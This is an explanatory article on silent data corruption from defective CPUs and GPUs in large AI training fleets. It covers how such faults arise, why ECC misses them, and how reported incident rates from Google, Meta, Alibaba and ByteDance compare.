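# Silent data corruption in AI training fleets as naturally occurring Byzantine faults

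## What silent data corruption is and how a training step is shared among machines

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from computer hardware that comes with no error signal. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which a graphics processing unit (GPU) multiplied two matrices and, without reporting an error, sometimes returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead of the correct −8.58 × 10²⁰. In a training run that uses thousands of GPUs, such a value can enter the next update of the whole model, and every machine then continues from the altered model.

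Silent data corruption is rare on any single device, but developers train large language models on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of GPU error patterns, cites reports of one such event every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini models. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a run goes wrong, engineers usually suspect their own code first and often lose weeks as a result.

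### What a hardware fault can do, and how long it lasts

A fault is a physical cause that can have different outcomes. Zheng and colleagues, who examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, distinguish crashes, detected errors and silent corruption. In a crash, the program terminates abnormally, for instance on an illegal instruction. A detected error is one that the hardware or software catches but cannot repair, so the program stops before the damage spreads. In silent corruption, the program continues with a wrong value.

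Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2025) reproduce a log that shows how disruptive a detected error can be. A job had been running for almost 23 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, when the system reported that two bits in the GPU's memory were wrong. The job ended eleven seconds later, and the machine took about 19 hours to return to service. But because the error was detected, nobody had to wonder whether the results were right.

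Silent data corruption raises no error when it happens, but it can cause a visible failure later. In one of ByteDance's cases, a defective GPU corrupted the step that assigns pieces of text to different parts of a model. The program kept running and crashed a few lines later, where two sets of data no longer matched in size. Zheng and colleagues point out that the code at the crash site was correct, so the engineers who followed the error message looked in the wrong place.

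Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is a single event in healthy hardware, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, after which the circuit works as designed. A permanent fault stays in the chip. An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same spot, often with changes in temperature, voltage or load. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, traces many intermittent and permanent faults to latent defects in the silicon, ageing, and aggressive voltage and clock frequency settings. Usage varies, and Lei and colleagues use only two classes, counting a fault as permanent if it recurs on the same device, even if days pass between recurrences. A defective GPU is one with a lasting fault, whether the fault shows constantly or intermittently. An incident is a confirmed occurrence of silent data corruption in a job, and one defective GPU can cause several.

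A permanent defect may still cause errors only rarely, because any one multiplication uses a small part of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The defect corrupts a result only when a computation passes through it, and often only when the numbers involved put it under strain. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, 50 times under identical settings on the same GPU that got the matrix product wrong, and one run diverged. They then repeated the suspect multiplication about 920,000 times and saw only three distinct wrong outcomes. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, the errors appeared only in certain numerical ranges.

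Across the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed, the share of replays (repeat runs of the workload that had raised the alarm) that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% down to 10⁻⁶%, or one in a hundred million. Whether a defect causes errors depends on time as well as input. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) notes that some latent defects corrupt results only after enough stress over the hardware's lifetime. One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every offline test right after a reboot, then went wrong again a month later with the same underlying fault.

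This picture is partly a result of selection, because ByteDance stress-tests its GPUs before using them for training and so excludes most of the chips that fail all the time. The defects that remain in the fleet tend to be hard to trigger.

### What error-correcting memory covers

Data-centre GPUs protect against flipped bits mainly with error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each block of data. When the hardware reads the data, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two have flipped, the mismatch shows that there is an error but not where, and the hardware reports an error like the one in the log above. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists this kind of protection for the main memory, both levels of cache and the register files, the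 small stores that feed the arithmetic units. NVLink, the connection between GPUs, detects transmission errors and resends the affected packets. On NVIDIA's older Volta chips, an error that ECC could not correct affected every program running on the GPU. A newer feature, which NVIDIA calls error containment, narrows the effect.

The arithmetic units are not on the white paper's list because of how ECC works. Memory should return what was written to it, so check bits computed at writing time are still valid at reading time. A multiplication produces a new number, and the check bits of the two inputs do not carry over to it. If a GPU reads 3 and 5 correctly from protected memory but computes 14, the memory stores 14 with valid check bits, and ECC does not detect the error.

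The general remedy is to compute everything twice. Car makers do this where safety rules require it. Two identical processor cores run the same software, and extra logic compares them as they run. According to a University of Cambridge page, this arrangement, known as dual-core lockstep, takes a lot of silicon area and power. Arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of AI training, so duplicating all of it would roughly double the bill. Software can check some operations with less computation than repeating them would take, but operators have to add these checks.

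ByteDance's experience mostly fits this division. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between a GPU's ECC error counts and its silent corruptions, and they rule out memory as a source because ECC protects it. But Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found a GPU on which a number saved in main memory came back with a single bit changed. ECC should repair such an error, but it never triggered, and they suspect that the ECC mechanism itself failed. This happened on one of the eight machines they examined closely, so memory looks like a minor source, but ECC does not completely rule it out.

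### One training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights over many steps, and every step follows the same procedure.

In the forward pass, the GPUs take a batch of text, turn it into numbers and send these through the layers of the model, mostly by multiplying them with the weight matrices. The intermediate results are the activations. At the end the model gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The loss, written L, is a single number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the text that really came next. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule of calculus to find, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w changed a little. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives:

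g = ∂L/∂w

To get through more text per step, a training job runs several replicas. A replica is one full copy of the model that processes its own share of each batch, and so each replica r arrives at its own gradient g_r. The replicas have to agree on one gradient before they change any weights. They do so by an all-reduce, an operation that sums or averages the contributions and gives every replica the same result. With R replicas the average is

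ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

The optimizer, the rule that changes the weights, then updates them. In its simplest form it computes

w_new = w_old − η ḡ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. All replicas started from the same weights and apply the same ḡ, so they end with the same weights, and the next step can begin.

The averaging step does not check its inputs. If one replica contributes g_r + δ instead of g_r, every replica receives ḡ + δ/R and uses it to update its weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites ByteDance's observation that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on all participating machines. The error can also affect later updates for a while, because common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients.

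The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages that training can restart from. Engineers can recover from an ordinary crash by going back to the latest checkpoint, and they lose little work. But silent corruption may have already damaged the latest checkpoint, so they first have to work out when the corruption started.

### Why a replica spans many GPUs

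Meta's Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training also needs memory for gradients, activations and optimizer data. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one replica of the model must be split across many GPUs.

Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, described above, replicas take different shares of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, so that several GPUs each compute part of the same product and then combine the parts. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, so that one group of GPUs holds the first few layers and passes its activations to the group that holds the next few. If a job splits each matrix over 8 GPUs and the layers over 16 stages, one replica fills 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and a cluster of 10,240 GPUs runs 80 replicas. Each GPU holds one slice of the weights,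 and the all-reduce combines its gradients with those from the 79 GPUs that hold the same slice in the other replicas.

So a defective GPU can corrupt other GPUs' results well before the all-reduce. If it produces a wrong activation in the forward pass, the GPUs in later stages get wrong results even though they compute correctly. The backward pass can then carry the error to earlier stages. By the time the replicas average their gradients, 127 healthy GPUs may be contributing wrong values along with the defective one.

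### What one flipped bit does to a number

How large δ becomes depends a good deal on which bit is wrong. Most training arithmetic uses bfloat16, a format that stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits after the leading 1. With s, e and m for these three fields, read as whole numbers, an ordinary value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

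The number 1.0 has s = 0, e = 127 and m = 0. An exponent field of 255, all ones, is reserved for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. Flipping one bit of 1.0 at a time gives very different outcomes:

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111111 0000001 | 1.0078125 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
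| Exponent bit of weight 1 | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Exponent bit of weight 64 | 0 00111111 0000000 | 2⁻⁶⁴, about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent bit of weight 128 | 0 11111111 0000000 | Infinity |
| Sign bit | 1 01111111 0000000 | −1.0 |

A change of less than one percent is hard to distinguish from the ordinary rounding errors of training. Infinity is usually easy to detect, because it soon turns other values into infinity or NaN, and training software commonly checks for both. Errors between these extremes are more troublesome. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 instead of 1.0 gives 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is finite and so passes a check for infinity. Many gradient values are well below 1, where flipping this bit also multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸.

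A single flipped bit is the simplest model of an error, but real defects may not fit it. On the three GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested in detail, the deviations ranged from enormous to less than a thousandth.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

The theory of distributed systems, which studies computers that work together by exchanging messages, classifies faults by what the other machines may have to handle. A component with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. One with a Byzantine fault may send anything: arbitrary values, plausible but wrong ones, or different values to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Without unforgeable signatures on their messages, the loyal generals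 can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so one traitor among three can prevent it. A Byzantine fault need not be deliberate, since the paper covers "random malfunction" as well as "malicious intelligence".

The paper also mentions a simplifying assumption that designers often make, that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Almost 40 years later, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google wrote in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that this assumption was a fiction and that most system software still relied on it. A GPU that returns a wrong product and keeps working violates the assumption. It is less clear that the GPU behaves like a traitorous general, because an all-reduce is designed to give every replica the same result, even when that result is wrong.

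## The first reports: defective processors at Google, Meta and Alibaba

According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), Google's engineers became aware of the problem in 2016 or 2017. The first large public reports followed in 2021 and concerned central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run databases, storage systems and websites. A CPU contains many cores, each of which executes its own stream of instructions, and one core can be defective while the others work correctly.

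### Google's mercurial cores

Hochschild and colleagues called cores that sometimes compute wrongly "mercurial" and reported a few of them per several thousand machines. These cores had passed the manufacturers' tests, and updates to the processor's built-in control code could not always fix them.

One core made the same mistake every time it ran AES, a standard encryption algorithm. It could correctly decrypt text it had encrypted itself, but decrypting that text on any other core produced gibberish, so a test that did both steps on the faulty core would have missed the problem. In another case, a few processors executed some rarely used instructions incorrectly, which caused a large data-analysis program to give wrong results. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, found a related fault on a cloud machine. A multiplication instruction sometimes returned the wrong result, and the company's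 software could no longer decrypt some of its stored data. Audits and stress tests of the software had found nothing wrong.

Google's engineers traced such faults by looking at which cores the errors occurred on. A software bug should appear on any core that runs the program. If crashes and failed checks from several programs concentrate on one core, the hardware is the more likely cause, and engineers can take the core out of service and test it further. Small changes to a program complicate the search, because a new version may use the defective part of the core far more often than the old one did, making it look as if the update introduced a bug.

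### A file size of zero at Meta

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that Meta's engineers had published the year before. Meta was processing compressed files with Spark, a system that spreads large computations over many machines. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned zero for a file that had contents. The software then skipped the file as empty, so its rows never reached the database. No error message appeared, because empty files are allowed.

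The engineers saw only that rows were missing from the database. They had to trace the missing rows to skipped files, the skipped files to the file-size calculation, and the calculation to one core of one machine. That core computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.24. Searches like this can take months.

A quick check of the suspect core might not have found the defect, because defects in CPUs, like those in GPUs, often cause errors only with certain inputs and operating conditions. They can also appear late. In one experiment, Dixit and colleagues ran the same sequence of calculations on a device once a day, and it gave correct results for six months before it failed.

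### Testing in and out of production

Processors used to get little testing. According to Meta (2022), the manufacturer tested them for a few hours, and the integrator, the firm that assembles the servers, for a couple of days at best. Meta tested them for a few more hours on arrival and after that tested only samples. Since 2019 it has repeatedly tested its whole fleet, using two systems that Dixit and colleagues compare.

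Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers on machines that are out of production for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. Ripple runs very short tests alongside a machine's normal work, so Meta's engineers have to tune it to each type of workload to avoid slowing users' programs.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | About 68 million in its lifetime | About 2.5 billion a month |
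| Average length of a test (calculated) | About a minute | About 40 milliseconds |
| Share of detected defects it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that it alone found | 23% | 7% |
| Time needed | Five to six months for nearly the whole fleet | 15 days for the 70% that both systems found |

Ripple is much faster than Fleetscanner and catches some defects that Fleetscanner cannot. These defects appear only when the processor switches frequently between the test and other work, which doesn't happen during Fleetscanner's long, uninterrupted tests. But the longer tests find more defects in total, so Meta runs both.

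The percentages cover a single family of CPU defects, and Dixit and colleagues note that the split varies with the type of defect. The percentages also count only defects that at least one of the two systems detected, so each system's coverage of all defects is at most what the table shows and could be much lower.

### Alibaba's million processors

The most exact figures from this period come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. Over 32 months they tested more than a million processors in Alibaba's 28 data centres, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found that 361 processors per million, or about one in 2,770, silently corrupted data. They broke the figure down by the stage at which the tests caught the defect:

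| Stage | Defective processors per million |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 77.6 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 18.0 |
| After installation of the system software, before production | 230.6 |
| Regular tests during production | 34.8 |
| Total | 361 |

Alibaba caught about 90% of these defective processors before they did any work for customers. Some of the rest passed several rounds of regular testing before they failed. The rounds take place only every three months, and defective processors caused problems in production. One led a service to report 26 cases of invalid data in about four and a half hours.

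The rate ranged from about 8 to 929 per million across nine processor designs, and newer designs were no better than older ones.

Wang and colleagues studied 27 of the defective processors closely. In about half of them only one core was defective, and in the other half all cores were. Nineteen made arithmetic errors, and the other eight failed to keep data consistent between cores. In one of these eight cases, one part of a program wrote data and a checksum into shared memory, and another part sometimes read a mixture of old and new values. The checksum then failed to match even though the calculations were correct.

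The arithmetic errors were often small. In 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% of them changed the value by less than 0.02%, and in 32-bit floating-point numbers, about 80% changed it by less than 5%. In 32-bit integers, however, 40% of the errors were larger than the correct value. A given defect also tended to flip the same bits repeatedly, sometimes several at once. Simulations of hardware faults often assume instead that every bit is equally likely to flip and that flips are independent.

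### Why heat matters

Some of the defects showed themselves constantly. In about half of the combinations of processor and failing test, errors came more than once a minute. Others appeared only about once in a hundred minutes, and for many of these temperature was decisive. On six of the 27 processors, the frequency of errors f rose exponentially with the core temperature T:

log₁₀ f = a + bT

where a and b are constants for the processor and the test. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, which is well within the normal working range. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors at all.

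Heat also explained some puzzling observations. One core produced errors only when its neighbours were busy, although the defective part belonged to that core alone. The cores shared a cooling device, so work on the others heated the defective core. Another processor failed one test only after a different test had heated it. On a third, errors became rarer after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and generated less heat.

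Errors also became more frequent when Wang and colleagues gave the defective processor more work while holding its temperature nearly constant. On one chip, seven tests used a defective instruction but only two failed. In general, the tests that failed used the defective instruction far more often than those that passed.

Defects that needed more heat also tended to cause errors less often, even once the processor was hot enough. To find all of these defects by testing, Alibaba would have to keep every processor hot for a long time, which can damage healthy processors.

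### Farron

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed Farron, a system that combines testing with temperature control. Alibaba's existing procedure gives all 633 tests equal time, although 560 of those tests had never detected an error in one environment with tens of thousands of CPUs. Farron spends most of its time on the tests that have found defects before, especially those that exercise the parts of the processor that the customer's program uses. It heats the processor with demanding work before testing begins.

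To avoid triggering defects that appear only in hot processors, Farron learns a program's normal working temperature and briefly reduces the workload when the processor gets hotter than that. If one or two cores are defective, Farron switches them off and keeps the others in use. If more are defective, it retires the processor. Alibaba's existing policy is to retire the processor even if only one core is defective.

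In one round of tests on six defective processors, Farron caught a larger share of the known errors than the existing procedure did. A round took about one hour on average instead of ten and a half. Farron's temperature control interrupted the workload for less than a second per hour on average. The researchers already knew these processors' defects, and Farron prioritises tests that have worked before, so it may do less well against a new kind of defect.

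### What has come out since 2025

Mitra and colleagues, writing from Google, report considerably worse figures than the early papers. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that the manufacturer's tests miss, at least ten times what the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms in Google's fleet, with no clear improvement in recent generations. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since their own tests also miss defects.

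The median defective CPU in Google's tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Alibaba's defective processors look far more error-prone, but Wang and colleagues measured them by repeating tests that each chip had already failed, whereas Google ran many different tests. Mitra and colleagues put checks into training workloads on AI accelerators known to be defective and got a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, close to Google's figure for CPUs.

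Google and Alibaba also report different results for testing before deployment, but their figures measure different things. On one widely used Google platform, this testing caught 12% of the defective machines. Tests after deployment caught 29%, monitoring for suspicious events caught 49%, and checks in users' own software caught the remaining 10%. At Alibaba, testing before deployment caught 90% of the defective processors. Google's 12% covers only a few days of testing after installation, and its total includes machines with defects that cause crashes. Alibaba's total contains only processors that failed a dedicated test for silent corruption, so it leaves out any processor that such tests always miss.

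Finding the defect inside a chip remains difficult. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that look most instructive. Even so, the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the returned chips. Another 29% failed tests they had passed when new, so these chips had deteriorated, usually long before the end of their expected life.

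*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Google, turns ordinary programs into tests by adding checks on individual instructions. Semiconductor Engineering reports that these checks, run on more than 3,000 servers, detected 39% more defective machines than the programs' own checks did. If so, the earlier counts were probably too low. Wang and Zhang return to the Alibaba work in *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters* and argue that current defences are inefficient partly because they rest on unrealistic assumptions.

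### Why the rates are hard to compare

A common shorthand is that one CPU in a thousand corrupts data silently. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for specialists in chip design, gives this figure for Google, Meta and Alibaba together. The companies' own figures are less uniform:

| Company and year of publication | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Defective cores, relative to machines | A few per several thousand |
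| Meta, 2022 | Devices | About 1,000 per million |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Processors | 361 per million |
| Google, 2025 | Chips | About 1,000 per million |

A defect rate can vary greatly depending on whether it is counted per machine, per processor or per core. Suppose a company has 3,000 machines, each with two 32-core processors, and finds three defective cores, each in a different machine. The rate is then one in 1,000 machines, one in 2,000 processors or one in 64,000 cores. Google's first estimate does not give enough detail to convert it into a rate per processor.

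The companies also had different standards of proof. Alibaba reported a processor as defective only after the manufacturer had confirmed it. Manufacturers often failed to reproduce the faults Google found, so this rule probably kept some defective processors out of Alibaba's count. For its 2025 figure, Google required only that a bug-free program produce silent errors on the machine. The test programs differed too. Google had found that a processor rarely has more than one defective core, but Alibaba found more than one in about half of its cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's tests are better at detecting faults in the coordination between cores.

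Finally, the companies own different mixes of processors, which could by itself account for the gap between 361 and 1,000 per million, since defect rates differed by a factor of more than 100 between the best and worst designs in Alibaba's fleet. The data support a rough range of a few hundred to a couple of thousand defective processors per million in a large mixed fleet, but they cannot show whether one company's hardware is more reliable than another's.

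## How often it happens during AI training

The CPU studies measured what share of processors are defective, but planning a training run requires an estimate of how often silent corruption will hit a job of a given size. Published figures about AI training often conflate the two, and some of the best-known figures mostly count events unrelated to silent corruption.

### Defective GPUs, incidents and errors

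Meta (2025) writes that silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, while random bit flips, an older problem, had fallen to one per million. Meta attributes the higher rate to the denser silicon in accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI, but does not explain how it measured the rate or over what period. The one-per-thousand rate is close to those that Google and Meta found for CPUs.

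The incident rate that matters for planning is the number of incidents divided by the total GPU-hours over the same period. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a job on 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

A defective GPU's error rate is how often it gives a wrong result while running, and it depends heavily on what counts as a result. On the GPU that Lei and colleagues tested with nanoGPT, 2% of training runs diverged, while the suspect matrix multiplication went wrong in at least three of every million repetitions. They also estimate an overall error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion, for the same GPU. They give no unit, but they probably mean the share of wrong numbers in the output, since one matrix multiplication produces many numbers.

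A simple formula connects the rates. If a share p of the GPUs is defective, and each defective GPU causes r incidents per hour on average, the fleet's incident rate is

λ = p × r

The incident rate alone is not enough to determine how many of a job's GPUs are defective. If a job on 10,000 GPUs has an incident every eight days on average, it could have one defective GPU that fails every eight days, 10 that each fail every 80 days, or 100 that each fail every 800 days.

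Real defective GPUs differ from each other even more than this. Zheng and colleagues estimate how long a defect stays hidden if engineers rely on the training loss to notice it. If a GPU visibly disturbs the loss in 1% of training steps, engineers would notice the defect after about 100 steps. At 0.01%, it would take about 10,000 steps, and ten or more checkpoints may be corrupted by then.

### The Llama 3 log

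The most detailed public log comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models. It covers 54 days in which Meta trained the largest of these models on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update firmware (the software built into the hardware) or to change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected:

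| Cause | Interruptions | Share of the 419 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| All other causes | 36 | 8.6% |

The 30.1% that Meta's table gives for faulty GPUs does not match its count of 148, but this mismatch does not affect the figure for silent corruption. Meta lists silent corruption as a "suspected" hardware problem, not a confirmed one, so some of the six interruptions may have had another cause.

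A much-quoted figure from this log is that the training run failed every 2.78 hours. Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, and 1,296 divided by 466 is 2.78, so the figure includes the planned interruptions. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, nevertheless present it as the interval between hardware failures. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper about keeping training jobs going through interruptions, gives 2.7 hours as the job's mean time to failure. The interval is quite different if one counts only some of the interruptions:

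| What one counts | Number in 54 days | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All interruptions | 466 | 2.78 hours |
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 3.1 hours |
| Confirmed or suspected hardware problems | About 327 | About 4 hours |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 9 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* correctly used the 419 unexpected interruptions to calculate one failure every three hours. Zheng and colleagues take 1.4% of the failures that supposedly came every 2.78 hours, although Meta calculated the 1.4% from the unexpected interruptions alone. This mistake is small, since it gives an interval of 8.3 days between silent corruptions instead of nine. Using 2.78 hours as that interval would be wrong by a factor of almost 80.

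Converting Llama 3's count into GPU-hours allows comparison with other jobs. The job used 16,384 GPUs over a period of 1,296 hours, or 21.2 million GPU-hours, so its six incidents amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. This slightly overstates the interval, because the GPUs did not train all the time. Meta reports that the job spent more than 90% of the period on useful training, so the correction is at most about a tenth.

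### Google's figures for Gemini

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, calls silent data corruption extremely rare but says Google could expect it to affect training at this scale "every week or two". Google trained the largest model on TPUs (tensor processing units), its own AI chips, in several data centres. The figure is an expectation rather than a count, and a rate per chip can't be calculated from it without the number of chips. It would match Llama 3's incident rate if Google used between about 10,500 and 21,000 chips.

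Two years later Google published a measurement. During the training run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report by Google's Gemini Team, describes, the system immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious. It did so for about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats turned out to involve genuine hardware corruption. The other 94% were false alarms. The share of steps with confirmed corruption was then

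0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

or about one step in 6,700. If a step took ten seconds, which is only an assumption for illustration, the run would have had a corrupted step every 18 or 19 hours. At 30 seconds per step it would be every two days or so.

Google counted corrupted steps, so its figure is hard to compare directly with an event every week or two, though it looks far worse. One defective chip can corrupt several steps in the few minutes the system took to exclude it. The run also used newer chips, in several groups of 8,960. Google's count omits corruption too small to make the metrics look suspicious, because the system did not repeat those steps.

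### ByteDance's 6,096 implicit errors

A much larger number comes from ByteDance, where Wan and colleagues logged the problems in 778,135 training jobs over three months. They call a failure explicit if it comes with a clear sign of its cause, such as an error message, and implicit if it does not. Zheng and colleagues cite 6,096 implicit errors directly after Meta's and Google's figures for silent corruption, so a reader could easily take them for the same thing. In fact most of them were jobs that had got stuck:

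| Implicit error | Count | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The job hangs, making no progress | 5,506 | 90.3% |
| The job slows down | 442 | 7.3% |
| NaN values appear | 148 | 2.4% |

(Wan and colleagues also give a total of 5,948, which leaves out the NaN cases.)

A hang is easier to notice than silent data corruption because the job stops. It can happen because of a network fault or because an engineer chose the wrong settings for loading a checkpoint. In one month, Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. The infrastructure, which includes networks and storage as well as GPUs, caused 21, and the users' code caused five. Defective GPUs occasionally make a job hang. In one case, six machines got stuck while evaluating a model, and after several days of stress tests ByteDance found that two of them had GPUs with defective arithmetic cores.

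The 148 NaN cases are more relevant to silent data corruption, because a corrupted number can easily turn into NaN. But bad training data and programming errors can also produce NaNs. In the large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced three of four NaN cases to infrastructure and one to code. Four cases are too few to infer much about what caused the other 144. Counting NaN values also misses every silent corruption that produces an ordinary-looking number.

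Another of their figures is close to Llama 3's 1.4%. In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, simpler remedies, such as restarting the job or undoing recent code changes, did not fix 1.23% of failures. For these, ByteDance used a replay test that it reserves for unknown faults such as silent corruption. The percentages that Wan and colleagues give for the different remedies would fit a total of 163 failures. If that was the total, the 1.23% represents only two failures, and its closeness to Llama 3's figure may well be a coincidence.

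### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

Lei and colleagues provide the best count so far, because they looked for silent corruption directly. They built checks into ByteDance's training software and ran it for 35 million GPU-hours of real training. The checks found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss.

The calculation for ByteDance is the same as for Llama 3. Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by 18 gives one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and a job with 10,000 GPUs takes about eight days to use that many:

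| | Llama 3 | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 21.2 million | 35 million |
| Incidents | 6 | 18 |
| GPU-hours per incident | 3.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Average interval with 10,000 GPUs | 15 days | 8 days |
| Average interval with 100,000 GPUs | 1.5 days | 19 hours |

ByteDance's GPUs had incidents at nearly twice the rate of Meta's, but the counts are small and the difference could be due to chance. If incidents occurred independently and at a constant rate, Llama 3's six incidents would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of about 2 to 13, and ByteDance's 18 with about 11 to 28. This gives overlapping ranges of 1.6 to 9.7 million GPU-hours per incident for Llama 3 and 1.2 to 3.3 million for ByteDance.

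The two companies also counted different things. Meta's six cases come from a list of interruptions, while only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure. If ByteDance had counted only those three, it would have reported one incident per 11.7 million GPU-hours, or one every seven weeks on 10,000 GPUs, and its GPUs would have looked three times as reliable as Meta's.

### Why there is no constant rate per GPU

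The risk appears to be concentrated in particular GPUs, so an average interval of 8 or 15 days does not mean that every GPU carries the same small risk every hour, as would be roughly true for cosmic rays. At ByteDance, 18 incidents occurred on only 13 GPUs. If 18 incidents fell at random on 10,000 GPUs, the chance of any GPU having more than one would be about 1.5%. Lei and colleagues could also reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days.

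So a job's risk depends mostly on whether it has a defective GPU. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six had loss spikes, several at different steps, and the engineers concluded that the cluster contained a defective GPU. A job of the same size with only healthy GPUs might run for months without an incident. The averages in the table are useful for a company that runs many jobs, or one very long one, but a poor forecast for any particular week.

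The incident rate also depends on whether the operator removes defective GPUs after their first incident. A defective GPU that passes the usual tests and goes back into service may add several incidents to the count instead of one. Lei and colleagues found 13 of their incidents in the first half of the deployment and only five in the second, and they credit the removal of defective GPUs. Assuming both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million, about the same as for Llama 3.

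Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if the rate had stayed constant, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about one time in ten, and more often if incidents come in clusters. Ageing also counteracts the improvement. Among the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, 25% were found in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of use and 10% more within six months. The remaining 40% appeared after about a year, so an operator who removes all known defective GPUs will still find new ones later. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made them more and more often.

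The share of GPUs that were defective also cannot be calculated without the size of the fleet. The 13 defective GPUs would be 0.13% of the fleet if the 35 million GPU-hours came from 10,000 GPUs running for 146 days, but 0.026% if they came from 50,000 GPUs running for 29 days. Either figure would describe GPUs that had already passed ByteDance's stress tests, so the share among newly delivered GPUs is probably higher.

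### What the counts miss

An interruption log can include silent corruption only if someone notices it or it eventually makes the job fail. At ByteDance, 15 of 18 incidents caused no visible failure. If the same proportion applied to Llama 3, the six logged cases would imply 36 incidents in total, or one every two and a half days on 10,000 GPUs. This only illustrates how many incidents the log could have missed, since Meta may have found some of its six cases through testing rather than visible failures.

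Meta's engineers saw few signs of hidden corruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the training as very stable, with few loss spikes and no interventions needed to correct divergence. Any incidents that escaped notice were probably too small or too brief to destabilize training, but they could still have done some damage that did not show up in the loss.

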